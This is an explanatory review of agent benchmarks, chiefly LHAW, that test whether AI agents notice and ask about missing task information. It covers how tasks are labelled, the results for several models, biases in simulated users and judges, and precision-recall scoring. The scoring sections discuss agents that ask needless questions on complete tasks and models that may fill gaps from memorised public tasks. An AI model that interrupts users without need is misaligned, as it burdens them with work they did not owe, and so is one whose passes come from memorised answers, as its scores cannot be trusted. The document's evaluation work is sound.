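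Finally, agents attempt each altered task several times. LHAW records the final state of each run, meaning which of the task's checks it passed, and sorts the tasks by the results:

- **Outcome-critical:** no run succeeds.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the final states differ.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds and ends in the same state.

Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the new request is complete. LHAW discards a variant if every run fails the original checks in the same way and a language model judges that the runs completed the task in the shortened prompt. Of 233 candidate variants made from 13 office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 variants from all three sources, of which 121 are outcome-critical.

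LHAW sorts tasks by what agents do, which is better than relying on someone's opinion of what matters, but its labels are less reliable than they sound. With three runs per task, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time without the missing fact will fail all three about a third of the time ($0.7^3=0.34$), and LHAW will label the fact critical.

The labels also depend on the agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 without a user solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 others, as we would expect if the labels were based on its own runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 without a user.

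Another problem with the office tasks is that few agents could finish them even with complete instructions, so Pu and colleagues accepted tasks on which agents made good partial progress. Models solved only 45% to 63% of the complete versions of the outcome-critical office tasks, so failures on the incomplete versions may often have causes other than the missing fact.

### What LHAW found

The table averages the results over the models tested. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column shows the share of the lost performance that the models regained when they had access to a simulated user.

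| Source | Complete | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

MCP-Atlas has the clearest results. On its outcome-critical variants, models solved at most 14% of tasks without a user to ask and between 42% and 76% with one, though two tables in the paper give slightly different figures. On the benign variants, they solved at least 90% without a user, and asking made little difference.

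How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions depended heavily on the kind of work. It asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas and 79% on the office tasks, but in only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in at least 81% of runs on all three. Both models solved 32 percentage points more of the MCP-Atlas variants when they could ask a user, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions to get the same gain.

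Across 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet 4.5 also asked fewer questions when told that the user was very busy (124) than when told that the user was sitting there waiting to help (266). The average ranged from 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user to 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one. This suggests that the model could partly tell which gaps mattered. But all of these tasks had something removed, so the figures don't show how often the model would interrupt a user who had left nothing out.

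GPT-5.2's result on SWE-Bench Pro needs particular caution. Its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, which is higher than its 88% on the complete tasks. If tasks were labeled outcome-critical because GPT-5.2 failed them, some of those failures were probably bad luck, and it would have solved a few of the tasks on a second attempt without help. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of runs to label the tasks and another to measure performance.

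### What can go wrong

The edited wording may reveal that something is missing. Deleting "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent could query that sentence because it is odd, without working out that the alignment is missing. Testers can train a classifier on word counts alone, as in the probe studies, to see whether it can separate complete requests from incomplete ones. They can also ask people which requests look edited. Removing irrelevant facts by the same method provides a control, because those edits should leave similar traces.

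Some missing information is easy to guess. One LHAW example omits the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the prompt still names an attendance file, a list of salary rates and a column called "Total Earnings", so a competent clerk wouldn't need to ask. Trial runs without a user should catch most such cases if they include the strongest model in the study.

A fact removed from the request can also remain elsewhere in the task. Huang and colleagues' procedure for building AM-Bench calls for comparing the complete and incomplete versions across tool names, descriptions, input formats, outputs and error messages. In the parcel test, an error message reading "label not valid for 3 kg" would reveal the missing weight as soon as the agent bought the wrong label.

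The test's instructions may reveal that something is missing. LHAW's standard prompt for agents includes the sentence "This task may be missing critical information" and an instruction to ask the user for it, so its results show how agents behave after a warning. A tool called "ask_user" is also a hint, though a weaker one. Researchers should run the test with no mention of questions, with a neutral note that the user is available, and with an explicit warning. When questions aren't mentioned, the agent still needs a way to ask them, such as an ordinary reply.

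#### Simulated users

A simulated user may be too helpful. The one in LHAW is given the complete prompt, the incomplete prompt and a list of the removed values, and is told to find what is missing and supply the exact value. It might therefore answer "Is there anything else I should know?" with the fact the agent failed to identify.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more of their information at the start, showed less real uncertainty and cooperated more readily. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Real customers could differ even more from the simulated users, because the participants had read full instructions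 for their roles and real customers may not know what the agent needs.

The bias can also work against the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that simulated the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reorder many rankings.

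Researchers can test quality measures for simulated users by adding faults to the simulated users on purpose and checking whether their scores drop. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with ten faults in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, including stating all the requirements at the start and approving broken work. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten. The team's own method detected all ten, but they designed it in response to the gaps they had found, so a new set of faults would be a fairer test.

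A researcher can check the simulated user by sending it vague questions and counting how often it reveals the missing fact, then sending it precise questions and counting how often it withholds that fact. People should also play the user in a sample of the tasks.

#### Judges

A judge who doesn't know the missing fact can't tell whether an answer met the user's need. The postage quote "Assuming it weighs under 2 kg, 6 euros" looks fine until the judge learns that the parcel weighs 3 kg. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) supplied such context as follow-up questions with answers. For instance, whether coffee is healthy depends partly on whether the person asking has high blood pressure.

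In one experiment, the models answered without the context and only the judges received it. Agreement among automated judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. These judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the context, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. Human judges preferred Gemini with or without the context, and the rise in their agreement was too small to be statistically significant. Context can therefore change an automated evaluation, but the evidence that it changes human judgments is weaker.

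A judge that has been given the fact may mark down a sensible assumption because it turned out to be wrong. The judge should therefore record separately whether the answer stated an assumption, whether the assumption named the right fact, and whether the assumed value was correct. To check the judge, researchers can include answers whose correct scores they know: a silent guess, a stated assumption, a list of prices by weight, and a question.

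#### Public tasks

LHAW's variants are public, and so are the software issues behind many of them. A model trained on the complete issue might fill the gap from memory. This could explain some of Sonnet 4.5's success on outcome-critical tasks, but so could clues in the code. Changing the hidden value helps distinguish between these explanations. If the original deadline was 10:00 and the test now uses 10:20, an agent that works to 10:00 without asking may be using the value from the original task. A private set of tasks, like HiL-Bench's, provides another check.

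### Four separate scores

A study should score noticing, identifying and acting separately, along with the final outcome.

| Score | What to measure | In the parcel test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How much more often the model signals a gap in incomplete tasks than in complete ones | It asks, states an assumption or lists prices by weight |
| Identifying | How often it names the removed fact | It mentions weight, not wrapping |
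| Acting | How often it chooses a suitable response | It looks in the file first, and doesn't buy a label on a guess |
| Final outcome | How often the task succeeds, compared with the complete version | It buys the 9-euro label |

The first score counts stated assumptions as well as questions, so a model doesn't lose points for stating an assumption instead of interrupting the user. Researchers should report any evidence from reasoning traces or probes separately.

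A test should report all four scores with and without a hint to ask for missing context. If the hint also makes the model ask more often about tasks that already include everything it needs, the model may only have become more cautious.

### A scoring example

Suppose two models each attempt 100 incomplete tasks and 100 complete ones. Model A responds with a question in 80 of the incomplete tasks and 60 of the complete ones, while Model B does so in 60 of the incomplete tasks and 5 of the complete ones.

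Model A has higher recall than Model B, 80% against 60%, but it also asks about most of the complete tasks. Subtracting the false-alarm rate (the share of complete tasks in which the model asks) from recall gives 0.20 for A and 0.55 for B, compared with 0 for a model that always asks. B is therefore much better at telling incomplete tasks from complete ones.

The difference matters more in ordinary use, where incomplete requests may be less common than in the test. If a share $\pi$ of requests is incomplete, $h$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of questions that are warranted is

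$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| Share of requests that are incomplete | Model A's questions warranted | Model B's questions warranted |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 57% | 92% |
| 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 13% | 57% |
| 5% | 7% | 39% |

At 10%, A would ask 620 questions in every 1,000 requests and B would ask 105. A would still miss fewer gaps, 20 compared with B's 40. If every question about an incomplete task obtains the missing fact, A is better only when a missed gap is more than about 26 times as bad as a question ($515/20$). That might be true for medical advice but is unlikely for parcel prices.

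These estimates need many complete tasks. Model B asked a question in 5 of 100 complete tasks, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If one request in ten is incomplete and B's measured recall is exact, anywhere from 37% to 76% of its questions could be warranted.

### How often real requests are incomplete

The 10% in the example is only an assumption, and the available evidence doesn't replace it with a firm number.

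Malaviya and colleagues examined 3,580 queries from five evaluation sets, most of them from the public site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18% as incomplete, meaning they lacked something essential, and only 2% as ambiguous. By a looser standard, three models all judged that 1,881 queries (53%) needed more context, though a model could answer many of these usefully in general terms.

People leave out details even when they have the complete instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat. They revealed all of it only 34% of the time. Some of the omitted details may not have mattered, and the annotators were not working on their own tasks.

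In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and found 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. They attributed 15% of these episodes to unclear, incomplete or inconsistent instructions, or roughly one for every eight sessions. Among episodes where the agent had misread what the developer wanted, they attributed 44% to such instructions. In one of these, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of page links.

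These figures leave out gaps the agent filled by guessing correctly and mistakes the developer fixed without comment. The causes are also hard to judge from a log. The model that labelled them agreed with experts 72% of the time and couldn't determine a cause for 27% of the episodes.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Pushback includes reports of broken code and rejections of finished work, so the difference between these rates doesn't show how often the agent failed to notice missing context. Even the category for corrections, which covers users supplying missing information, includes a case where the agent had overlooked an available data field.

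The sample is also selective. Developers chose to install the logging tool, and a session is missing from the data if they abandoned the agent's work. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids part of this problem by collecting the logs that GitHub publishes for its cloud agents, without requiring developers to opt in. Researchers could draw a random sample of tasks from those logs and ask the developers which facts the agent needed but could not have found in the request or the project.
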